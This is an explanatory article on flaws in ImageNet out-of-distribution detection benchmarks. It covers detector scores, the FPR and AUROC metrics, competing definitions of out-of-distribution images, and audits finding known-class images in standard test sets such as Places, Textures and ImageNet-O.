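# Flaws in ImageNet out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and what detectors estimate

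## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising images that show none of the classes an image classifier learned in training. Researchers call these images out-of-distribution (OOD) and images that show a learned class in-distribution (ID). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a detector that still serves as the baseline and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), gave the task its name. A medical diagnostic system, for example, should refer a case to a doctor when the disease was absent from its training data, but a classifier without a detector will assign the case to one of the diseases it was trained on.

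Most large-scale work on out-of-distribution detection starts from classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measures progress by the drop in error on a few test collections. Two papers from a group at the University of Tübingen affect how to interpret that progress. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that many of the test collections contain images that show one of the 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that several detectors trained with outlier images estimate combinations of the same two probabilities.

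### From class probabilities to a score

A classifier for 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs. Given an image x, the network computes in its last internal layer a long list of numbers, the features, and from weighted sums of these it computes one number per class, the logit f_y(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

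These are all positive and add up to one. No output stands for "none of these", so when a photograph shows an object outside the 1,000 classes, the classifier still divides all the probability among them and returns the class with the largest share. That share can be large because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a big lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit received 91% of the probability on average.

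A detector adds a second output, the score S(x), and a threshold. Under the convention that a higher score means "more likely ID", the detector accepts the image if S(x) reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. Depending on the application, a person may then take over after a rejection, a vehicle may steer towards a safe state, or the system may give no answer. Developers usually set the threshold using only ID images, since nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up. They customarily choose a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

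Many detectors are post-hoc, which means they compute their score from an already trained classifier without training it further. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, maximum softmax probability, uses the probability of the top class as the score. This can work even when noise gets a high probability, because a score only has to put images in the right order. In the noise experiment, real digits mostly received more than the 91% that noise received, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten.

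Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σ e^{f_j(x)} (strictly, this is the negative energy). It retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards because it depends only on the differences between them. In a classifier with three classes, for example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.94, and so do logits of 1, −2 and −3, but the energy scores are 5.07 and 1.07. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind from a classifier of small photographs. An ID image and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. They argue that training tends to raise the score on ID images. However, the ordinary training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so it does not itself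 fix their common level. Experiments are needed to determine how much can be inferred about unfamiliar images from that level.

Feature-based detectors use the last internal layer with or instead of the class outputs. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, the Mahalanobis score. The method averages the features of the training images in each class. A new image's score is minus the squared distance from its features to the nearest class average, with distance adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction. An image whose features lie far from every class average therefore gets a low score, however confident the softmax output is.

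Another approach, Outlier Exposure, changes the training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) adds images from outside the known classes to the training data, along with a second loss term that pushes the classifier's probabilities on them towards an even spread over all the known classes. The hope is that the classifier will also spread its probabilities more evenly on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

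The number of methods has since grown considerably. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compare 21 post-hoc detectors in four groups: those that use only the logits, those that alter the last-layer activations or the classifier's weights before computing a logit-based score, those that rely on features, and those that combine features and logits.

### FPR and AUROC

Two numbers dominate the comparisons. Suppose that a detector gives these invented scores to ten ID and five OOD images:

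| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41 |
| OOD | 0.77, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30, 0.12 |

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. With only ten ID images, accepting nine gives 90%, so the threshold must accept all ten, which puts it at 0.41. Three of the five OOD images (0.77, 0.58 and 0.45) score above that, so the FPR is 60%. This result depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID image. If that image had scored 0.58, the threshold would have been 0.58, only two OOD images would have passed, and the FPR would have been 40%. The FPR is much more stable with 45,000 ID images, but it still depends on the score that separates the lowest 5% of ID images from the rest.

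AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. The example has 10 × 5 = 50 pairs of ID and OOD images. Six ID images score higher than the OOD image at 0.77. Eight score higher than the one at 0.58 and one ties with it, which counts as 8.5. Nine score higher than the one at 0.45, and all ten score higher than each of the last two. The total is 43.5, so the AUROC is 43.5 / 50 = 87%. Guessing would give 50%.

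An AUROC of 87% seems good and an FPR of 60% seems poor, but both describe the same fifteen images. Which detector is better can also depend on the measure. In experiments on a ten-class classifier, Liu and colleagues replaced maximum softmax probability with energy. On a collection of texture photographs, this improved the FPR from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened the AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every number in the table would change neither. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, and prove that this holds exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores also have the same FPR.

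FPR figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers treat the OOD images as the positives. Hendrycks and colleagues do this, so their FPR is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the table above, catching all five OOD images requires flagging every image that scores 0.77 or lower. That includes four ID images, so the FPR is 40%, compared with 60% under the first definition. AUROC is the same either way.

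### ImageNet, WordNet and degrees of unfamiliarity

The classes of ImageNet come from WordNet, an English database that groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one concept. "Crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are two synsets, and they are also separate classes in ImageNet-1K (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). WordNet arranges its noun synsets in a hierarchy that links general parent classes to more specific child classes. The full ImageNet collection, usually called ImageNet-21K, had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

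ImageNet-1K is a set of 1,000 classes that the organisers of an annual recognition contest selected from ImageNet. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives its size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers test on the validation images. The organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another, but many have children elsewhere in ImageNet. For instance, "quail" is one of the 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21K also has a class for the bobwhite quail. Removing the 1,000 classes from ImageNet-21K therefore does not leave only unknown objects.

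*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) roughly divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD images, which show unseen classes that resemble the known ones, and far-OOD images, which differ substantially in content or domain. For a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photographs of other classes from a similar collection are near-OOD, and pictures of house numbers are far-OOD.

This division mixes up two kinds of change. The object may belong to a new class (a semantic shift), or the image may have a new style, such as blur, a drawing in place of a photograph, or a different camera (a covariate shift). Only the first makes an image OOD. A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) stress in *OpenOOD v1.5*, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Mixing up the two shifts can also make detectors look better than they are. If every OOD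 image in a test comes from a source with its own look, a detector that responds only to the look will do well even if it is insensitive to the object. Zhang and colleagues left out two older test sets because visible artefacts in the images made detection trivial. They also run a harder test in which the ID side includes corrupted, stylised and freshly collected images of the known classes, and report that it is a significant challenge for all current approaches.

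### The usual ImageNet test

Most ImageNet papers follow the protocol from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021). Earlier work had mostly used small images and ten or a hundred classes, and Huang and Li showed that results at that scale do not carry over to larger ones. They trained one network design on random selections of ImageNet classes and used maximum softmax probability as the detection score. The average FPR rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of classes increased from 50 to 1,000.

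Their test uses ImageNet-1K as the ID data and takes the OOD images from four other collections. From iNaturalist, a database of plant and animal species, they picked by hand 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K and sampled 10,000 images. SUN and Places are collections of scenes. Huang and Li chose 50 categories from each, such as forest and iceberg in SUN, and again sampled 10,000 images per collection. They took the fourth, Textures, whole: 5,640 images of patterns. The selection worked on categories, and it was here that known classes slipped in, as Bitterwolf and colleagues later found. Each detector gets one FPR per collection and then the plain average of the four. Part of Huang and Li's results, with FPR in per cent, looks like this:

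| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| MOS | 9.28 | 40.63 | 49.54 | 60.43 | 39.97 |

MOS, their own method, splits the 1,000 classes into groups of related ones and adds an "others" output to each group. An image assigned to "others" in every group counts as OOD. MOS performs best on average by a wide margin. But the Mahalanobis score, the worst of the four methods on average, is the best on Textures, so a paper that reported only Textures would have ranked it first. The plain average also gives each Textures image nearly twice the weight of an image from the other collections, because Textures has fewer images.

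Such selective reporting was one of the complaints behind OpenOOD, a shared codebase and set of benchmarks. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed that some authors reported results only for datasets on which their method did well, and that even papers using the same benchmark prepared the images differently. They therefore ran more than 30 methods in one framework. In the second version, Zhang and colleagues specified the ImageNet test in more detail. They use 45,000 validation images as the ID test data and keep the other 5,000 for tuning, together with a held-out set of OOD images, because several earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, the 5,879 images that the Tübingen group checked by hand. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O,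 a selection from a large general photograph collection, and drops SUN and Places. The main results are the average AUROCs for each group.

The definition of "near" has changed. Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in class, and far-OOD data as also differing clearly in style. Zhang and colleagues found that distinction hard to apply to 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted the ImageNet collections by how difficult existing detectors found them. This is a reasonable way to organise a table, but the gap between the groups cannot count as a discovery, since difficulty decided the grouping. Their table does show where newer methods have gained. On a standard ResNet-50 network, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. ASH, a 2023 method that alters the last-layer activations, is the best post-hoc detector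 on both groups, with 78.17% and 95.74%. It gains about two points on the near group and ten on the far group.

The ID test images also include some that belong to none of the ID classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators review 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class, and confirmed that 655 show an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes. These make up 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images, all of which the usual test counts as ID.

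## What counts as an image outside the known classes

Rozumnyi and colleagues judged that 655 validation images belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Making that judgment requires a rule, and so does collecting OOD images. The rule is hard to set because a photograph usually contains several things, class names overlap, and the classifier may fail to recognise a known object in a blurred or stylised picture. Researchers have settled these points in different ways.

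### No known object anywhere in the image

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD if it contains no object from any known class, not even in the background. They say existing evaluations already rely on this assumption. A single visible object from any of the 1,000 classes therefore makes an image ID.

Applying the rule also requires deciding what belongs to a class. Each ImageNet class is a synset with one or more keywords. The makers of ImageNet searched the web for variations of each keyword, then had people check the results against the synset's definition, so many images fit only some of their class's keywords. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that an OOD test image must not fall under any keyword of any class. When they audited other people's test sets, however, they ignored unclear images that fit only some of a class's keywords. As a result, unclear images don't count against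 a detector or a test set.

Under the strict reading, an image of a Sumatran orangutan does not belong in an OOD test set, because a classifier that labels it "orangutan" is correct. This holds even though one of the known class's keywords, "Pongo pygmaeus", covers only the Bornean species; the others are "orangutan", "orang" and "orangutang". A northern elephant seal does count as OOD. It looks something like a sea lion, which is a known class, but none of that class's keywords cover it, and it visibly lacks the external ears that sea lions have. For decisions like these, the group consulted the short definitions in WordNet, dictionaries and, in difficult cases, Wikipedia.

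"Police dog" and "alley cat" are ImageNet-21K classes outside the 1,000 known classes, and WordNet lists neither as a parent or child of the breeds that the known classes cover. A program that removes all relatives of the known classes would therefore leave them in. Yet the police dogs are mostly German shepherds, a known class, and the alley cats belong to one or another of the known cat classes. Under the rule, whether such an image counts as outside the known classes depends on what it shows, not on its label.

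*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports the same gap for "herbivore", which includes photographs of cattle although WordNet does not connect the two. Its test set excludes every class below "organism", which avoids the problem but removes all animals and plants. The paper also describes pairs of classes that a photograph cannot separate. A viola differs from a violin mainly in size, which a photograph does not show without something for comparison. "Aqualung" is not a known class, but "scuba diver" is, and nearly every photograph of the breathing apparatus shows a diver wearing it. Under the no-known-object rule, the status of a photograph of a lone viola is unclear, and most aqualung photographs are ID.

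People who know the classes well can still disagree about whether an image is OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues also require that no object of a known class be visible anywhere in an OOD image. The validation images they reviewed included 474 that the earlier relabelling project had judged to show no known class. Their annotators confirmed 205 of these as OOD, found a known object in 197 and could not decide on 72. These images were unusually hard, so the rate of disagreement would be lower on ordinary photographs.

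### Rival definitions

One alternative is to judge a photograph by its main object alone. This is close to what Yang and colleagues (2023) call new-class detection, in which an image is ID if it comes from a training class and OOD otherwise. That definition relies on the label in the source collection, which usually names the main object if each photograph has one label. Textures is an exception because it sorts its images by pattern. Bitterwolf and colleagues found zebras in it under "striped", which is not one of the 1,000 classes, although zebra is.

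The phrase "out-of-distribution" suggests a statistical definition. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the task is to detect test samples drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and what "distribution" means depends on the application. Researchers often treated each dataset as its own distribution. Yang, Wang and colleagues objected to this in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A common test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes including "dog", as the ID data and Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, as the OOD data. Tiny-ImageNet includes golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, so a perfect detector had to tell CIFAR-10's dogs from Tiny-ImageNet's.

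They sorted the images again by meaning. They moved every Tiny-ImageNet class that matched a CIFAR-10 class to the ID side, then moved images from unrelated categories that happened to contain a known class. In all, they moved 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images. This amounts to the no-known-object rule, two years before the Tübingen audit. Whether an image counts as ID depends heavily on the list of classes. Of 10,000 scene photographs from LSUN, 2 counted as ID for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 2,429 for CIFAR-100's hundred.

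On the re-sorted Tiny-ImageNet test, the FPR of the energy score rose from 1.56% to 50.6%, and those of the two other methods tested rose from below 0.5% to 55.0% and 68.6%. Arithmetic accounts for much of this rise. There are now 11,207 ID images, so accepting 95% of them means accepting 10,647, including at least 647 of the 1,207 moved images. Suppose a detector scores every CIFAR-10 image above every Tiny-ImageNet image but cannot tell the moved images, such as dogs, from the rest of Tiny-ImageNet. To accept 647 of the moved images, it must also accept about 54% of the OOD images. The reported FPRs are near or above that, which fits the suspicion that the detectors had been recognising which collection an image came from. But the same assumptions give an AUROC of about 95%, while the energy score's fell from 99.5% to 90.4%, so the re-sorting was probably not the only difference between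 the two tests.

The semantically coherent setting is still in use. It also covers training, where the detector learns from labelled ID images and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use energy scores to sort that mixture into ID, OOD and uncertain images, and discard the uncertain ones.

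Researchers also disagree about changes of style. The 2021 survey notes that most work looks only for new meanings, but that some authors also want to reject blurred or otherwise altered images, because classifiers are usually less accurate on them. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) targets such images. Its detector has to separate ImageNet photographs from copies with added fog or blur or with altered contrast. By contrast, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) requires a detector to flag new meanings but accept familiar ones in a new style. In its digit benchmark, the numerals 0 to 9 remain ID when their appearance changes. Zhang and colleagues take this second view, as their blurry dog example showed.

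In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue against counting restyled images as all ID or all OOD, since a classifier copes with some and fails on others. They want a detector to reject whatever the given classifier gets wrong and keep whatever it gets right, in any style. This also applies to ordinary validation images. The usual test counts all of these as ID, so it rewards a detector for accepting a photograph that the classifier has mislabelled. Zhu and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50. The FPR of maximum softmax probability was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. Both figures average over the four usual OOD collections, including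 the known-class images in them.

Yang and colleagues (2023) call this approach failure detection. It fits the usual purpose of OOD detection, which is to keep a system from acting on wrong answers. But the set of ID images changes with each classifier, so any difference between two networks' scores comes partly from testing them on different ID images. Yang and colleagues also point out that a system meant to learn new categories needs to know which images show something new, and an image of a known class, such as a dog, doesn't become new when the classifier mislabels it.

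Three cases show how far the definitions diverge. The first is a real photograph that Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss, and the other two are invented:

| Definition of OOD | Flying fox in front of oranges | Blurred dog of a known breed, classified correctly | Sharp photo of a known breed, classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known object visible | ID | ID | ID |
| Main object unknown | OOD | ID | ID |
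| New meaning or new style | OOD | OOD | ID |
| Classifier's answer is wrong | depends on whether "orange" is a right answer | ID | OOD |

### The pole at the roadside

The no-known-object rule is most open to dispute when the known object is in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole, which is a known class, beside it. They ran a strong Vision Transformer and a weaker ResNet-50 on the photograph, with maximum softmax probability as the score. For both classifiers, a threshold of 38% accepts 95% of ID images. The transformer gave "pole" a probability above 38%, so the detector accepted the photograph. The ResNet-50 gave no class a probability that high, so the detector rejected it. If a test set lists the photograph as OOD, the transformer's result counts as an error and the ResNet-50's as a success.

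One can object that the test set has it right:

1. A detector should accept an image only if the classifier's answer will serve the person who wants it.
2. The classifier returns one class for the whole photograph, so that person will take the class as a description of the photograph.
3. The photograph is of a road, and the pole is incidental.
4. "Pole" therefore misdescribes the photograph, and the detector should have rejected it.

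Bitterwolf and colleagues reject the second premise. The classifier's task is to choose, from 1,000 class names, one that fits something in the image. The photograph contains a pole, so "pole" is a correct answer, and a benchmark that marks it as a mistake produces what they call a false "false positive". They add that present models often miss known objects that are partly hidden or far in the background, so such images may do little harm now, but the benchmark will penalise later models that recognise these objects.

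Even if rejecting the image was the right outcome, there is little reason to credit the ResNet-50, the weaker detector, with skill. Its probabilities were spread out because it recognised nothing, not because it detected the pole and discounted it as unimportant. Maximum softmax probability cannot measure whether an object matters to the picture.

The flying fox is a harder case for the reply. The photograph shows this large bat, which is not a known class, in front of oranges, which are. The transformer predicted "orange" and the detector accepted the image. The ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with a probability below the threshold, so the detector rejected it. The transformer did well for someone sorting pictures of fruit, but for someone identifying animals, an accepted "orange" hides the fact that the animal is unknown, and the second premise of the objection holds. The disagreement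 is over what the single class should tell its user, which ImageNet does not specify because it has no particular user. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that the best detector can vary with the application.

Under failure detection, if "orange" counts as correct, this photograph is ID for the transformer and OOD for the ResNet-50, and both detectors decided correctly. But Zhu and colleagues use the dataset's label to represent what a person expects. If that label is "flying fox", both classifiers are wrong and only the ResNet-50's detector decided correctly.

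People building a test set don't have to decide whether an image with an unknown animal in front and known fruit behind counts as outside the known classes. They can leave it out, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do with such images in NINCO.

### Conclusions that depend on the definition

Whether a newer detector beats the baseline can depend on whether misclassified ID images should be accepted. Yang and colleagues (2023) compared maximum softmax probability with Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as the score, on their own OOD images and averaged the AUROC over 13 networks. Max-Logit scored higher in new-class detection (80.5% against 79.8%) but lower in failure detection (84.1% against 86.9%). The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically, and the results differed because Max-Logit ranked more of the misclassified ID images near the top.

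Whether a detector's sensitivity to style is a fault also depends on the definition, since a strong response to fog is the goal under one definition and an error under another. The Tübingen group's 2022 proof uses another meaning of "in-distribution", in which p(i|x) is the probability that an image came from the ID data rather than from the outliers used in training. The choice of outliers therefore helps determine what counts as outside. If the outliers include photographs of known classes, even a perfect estimate will give such photographs a lower probability of being ID, although the no-known-object rule counts them as ID.

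The audit of the standard test sets depends only partly on the definition. When a source category coincides with a known class, as "hayfield" does with "hay", its images are ID under both the main-object rule and the no-known-object rule. A pole or a few oranges in the background make an image ID only under the no-known-object rule. Under the main-object rule, the audit's shares of known-class images, which exceed half in some test sets, are therefore upper limits. The images that remain after cleaning contain no known object, so they are OOD under either rule, and the choice of rule does not affect a detector's error on them.

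## Known-class images in the standard test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which known classes get into an OOD test set. Contamination is categorical when a whole category of the source collection coincides with a known class or falls under it. For example, the scene collection Places has a category "hayfield", and "hay" is one of the 1,000 known classes. Carefully comparing the two lists of names is enough to find such a category, and dropping it solves the problem.

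Contamination is incidental when a known object happens to appear in an image from an otherwise unknown category. For example, a photograph of the sky may show an aeroplane, and a photograph of a table knife may show a plate. Comparing category names with class names does not reveal these cases, so someone has to look at the images. The known object can also be the main object. If a photograph filed under "striped" in Textures mainly shows a zebra, it is ID even under the main-object rule.

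### The 2023 audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the most common test sets and searched them by eye for objects from the 1,000 classes. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample, and calculated the share of known-class images among the rest:

| Test set | Source of the images | Known-class images |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene categories | 59.5% |
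| Species | species with no class of their own in ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the known ones in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes near the known ones in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | classes from the 2010 ImageNet contest | 26.9% |
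| Textures | 47 categories of pattern | 25.6% |
| Textures, four categories removed | 43 categories of pattern | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a classifier was confident about | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | general photographs, checked by people | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

The standard error of a share p among n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). Places had the most unclear images, about 27 of the 400, which leaves 373. The standard error of its 59.5% share is therefore √(0.595 × 0.405 / 373), or about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 54.5% to 64.5%. The unclear images make little difference, since the share in the full sample would be 62% if all 27 showed a known class and 55.5% if none did.

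The order of Places, Species and SSB-easy is uncertain because of sampling error, and the true share of known-class images in SSB-easy could be slightly under half. The margin for the iNaturalist plants is only about 1.5 points, so the difference between the top and bottom of the table is not due to chance. These margins do not include errors by auditors, who can overlook a small object in a corner or mistake an unfamiliar animal for a known one.

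### Scene categories

Huang and Li's list of 50 Places categories includes "hayfield", "corn field" and "lagoon", which according to Bitterwolf and colleagues fall under the known classes for hay, corn, and sea and lake shores. The list also includes "ocean", where most photographs show a seashore, and "underwater", where most show a coral reef or a scuba diver. Comparing names misses these overlaps because Places categories are named after the scene, while ImageNet classes are mostly named after the things in it.

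These five categories account for only a small part of the 59.5%. If the 50 categories are about the same size, these five contain 10% of the images, so at least 55% of the images in the other 45 must also show a known class. One likely reason is that ImageNet-1K includes landscape classes such as "cliff", "valley" and "alp", any of which could appear in a photograph filed under "badlands" or "glacier".

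### Class names from ImageNet-21K and WordNet

Six of the sets in the table take their images from ImageNet itself. Their makers assumed that a class outside the 1,000 contains only images of unknown things. The set of 360 classes has 15,000 images from classes in the 2010 contest that the organisers dropped in 2012, when they fixed the present list. ImageNet-1K-OOD has 50,000 images from 1,000 classes drawn at random from ImageNet-21K, excluding the known ones.

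The class names don't separate as cleanly as this assumes. Bitterwolf and colleagues give examples of overlap that can be sorted by how the two things are related:

| Relation to the known class | Class in the test set | Known class |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of it | king vulture, rainbow lorikeet, analytical balance | vulture, lorikeet, scale |
| A part of it | organ pipe | organ |
| The plant it grows on | orange tree | orange |
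| A preserved form of it | pickle | cucumber |
| A job that it often does | police dog | German shepherd |

A filter based on WordNet's parent and child links can find the king vulture under "vulture", but it will miss the cases in the other rows, which involve different relations.

ImageNet-21K also includes some classes that are more general than the known ones, such as "bird". A photograph labeled "bird" may show one of the known kinds of bird. The label is correct, but too general to tell whether it does.

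Each image has only one label, so an image labeled with one class may also contain an object from an unrelated class. For example, nobody had checked whether the photographs labeled "table knife" also showed plates.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) shows that choosing classes far from the known ones in WordNet does little to exclude known-class images. SSB has an easy half of 1,000 classes that are far from the known classes in the WordNet tree and a hard half of 1,000 classes that are closer. Known-class images make up 53.4% of the easy half and 41.6% of the hard half, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. A class that is far from every known class in the tree may still be something people usually photograph alongside known objects.

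ImageNet-O was built by removing the known classes from ImageNet-21K and keeping images to which a ResNet-50 gave a high top probability, in order to find images that fool a classifier. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) reports that high-quality images were then picked by hand. But a classifier is also confident when it is right, so keeping high-confidence images tends to concentrate any known objects that the removal of classes missed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate images show a known object, and that the classifier is confident about 60% of these and 10% of the rest. Then 30 known-class images and 95 others are kept, which raises the known-class share from 5% to 24%. The selection by hand may have removed some of the known-class images, since ImageNet-O's share of 20.2% is the lowest among the sets from ImageNet-21K.

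### Species, textures and general photographs

Species is a test set designed for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet-21K. It contains 700,000 photographs from the iNaturalist database, covering 1,316 species that are not in ImageNet-21K, mostly animals, plants and fungi. A species can be missing from ImageNet-21K and still belong to an ImageNet-1K class, because some of those classes are very broad. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the fungi, the largest of the ten groups in Species, largely coincide with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom".

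Huang and Li also selected images by species for their iNaturalist set, and only 2.5% of those images show a known class. Their method was the same kind of name comparison that failed on Places. It probably worked here because ImageNet-1K has very few plant classes, so a wild plant seldom falls under one.

The labels in Textures describe surfaces rather than objects, so they give almost no information about whether a known object is present. Four of the 47 categories do correspond to known classes, namely "bubbly" (bubble), "honeycombed" (honeycomb), "cobwebbed" (spider web) and "spiralled" (spiral). Wang, Li and colleagues removed these four in a 2022 paper on the ViM detector, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in about 20% of the remaining images.

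These figures allow a rough split between the two kinds of contamination, which the audit's table combines. Textures has 120 images per category, so the four categories contain 480 images. If all of them show a known class, and 20% of the other 5,160 do as well, the total is about 1,510 images, or 27% of the collection, close to the 25.6% that the audit measured directly. On this estimate, about a third of the contamination in Textures is categorical and the rest is incidental, so dropping the four categories would leave most of it.

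The ViM paper also introduced OpenImage-O, for which human labellers judged individual photographs from a large general collection. Known objects are common in such photographs, but only 4.9% of the set, around 860 of 17,632 images, shows one that the labellers missed. That share is far lower than in any set that relied on ImageNet class names.

### The missing figure for SUN

SUN is one of the four collections in the usual ImageNet test, but the audit's table omits it, and nobody appears to have published a contamination rate for it. Huang and Li knew that SUN and ImageNet-1K share categories, so they chose 50 nature-related categories that they considered unique to SUN. Their Places list includes 38 of these names, such as "hayfield", "corn field" and "ocean". If a category contains similar photographs in both collections, a large part of the SUN set must show known classes too. Its rate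 could be somewhat lower than that of Places, however, because the SUN list doesn't include "lagoon" or "underwater".

The closest thing to an audit is a check in *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a detector of that name. On SUN and Places, an older detector called PostMax did slightly better than COSTARR with a large Vision Transformer. To find out why, the researchers collected every image that PostMax rejected and COSTARR accepted, and compared each with the most similar training image from the class the network had predicted. In Places, all of these images clearly overlapped with the training images, and in SUN nearly all did.

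This is good evidence that SUN contains known-class images, but we can't estimate how many from it. The images were not a random sample, because COSTARR had accepted all of them and a working detector mostly accepts images that show something known. The researchers also looked only at disagreements that counted against their own detector. Images that COSTARR rejected and PostMax accepted might have shown known classes as well.

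### Earlier warnings and later descriptions

Researchers had noticed the problem before the audit. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* used 74 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, after dropping those that resembled CIFAR-10 classes. A year later, Yang, Wang and colleagues re-sorted CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet images by what they show, as the previous section described. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, also list contamination among the weaknesses of small collections such as CIFAR and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

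Most people who noticed the problem in ImageNet test sets responded by filtering out categories by name. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) notes that SUN and ImageNet-1K have overlapping categories, and uses 50 SUN categories that it describes as disjoint from the ImageNet labels. Wang, Li and colleagues filtered Textures in the same way. Such filtering removes categorical contamination if the filter is good enough, but it doesn't remove incidental contamination.

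Since the audit, papers have continued to describe these sets as free of known-class images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) describes Huang and Li's Places sample as filtered to eliminate overlap with the known classes, and the Textures images as disjoint from them. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes ImageNet-O as 2,000 images that are semantically distinct from the 1,000 classes, although the audit found a known class in about a fifth of the images it sampled. These descriptions match what the makers of the sets intended.

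*COSTARR* took the audit into account and moved its results on Places, SUN and SSB to a supplement. However, it gives the overlap in OpenImage-O as 20%, whereas the audit found 4.9%.

### A known class in the fitting data

Contamination can also involve the data used to fit a detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a case from Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a document classifier, measures how the document's internal representation changes, and compares these measurements with those of the training documents. As with the Mahalanobis score, a document far from the centre of the training data gets a low score.

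With memos as the OOD class, this detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It rated a memo as more in-distribution than another test document about two times in three. Two simpler detectors that used the classifier's features directly reached 55.5% and 63.4%. Yet a linear classifier with access to the OOD labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly in all five runs, so the information needed to detect them was there.

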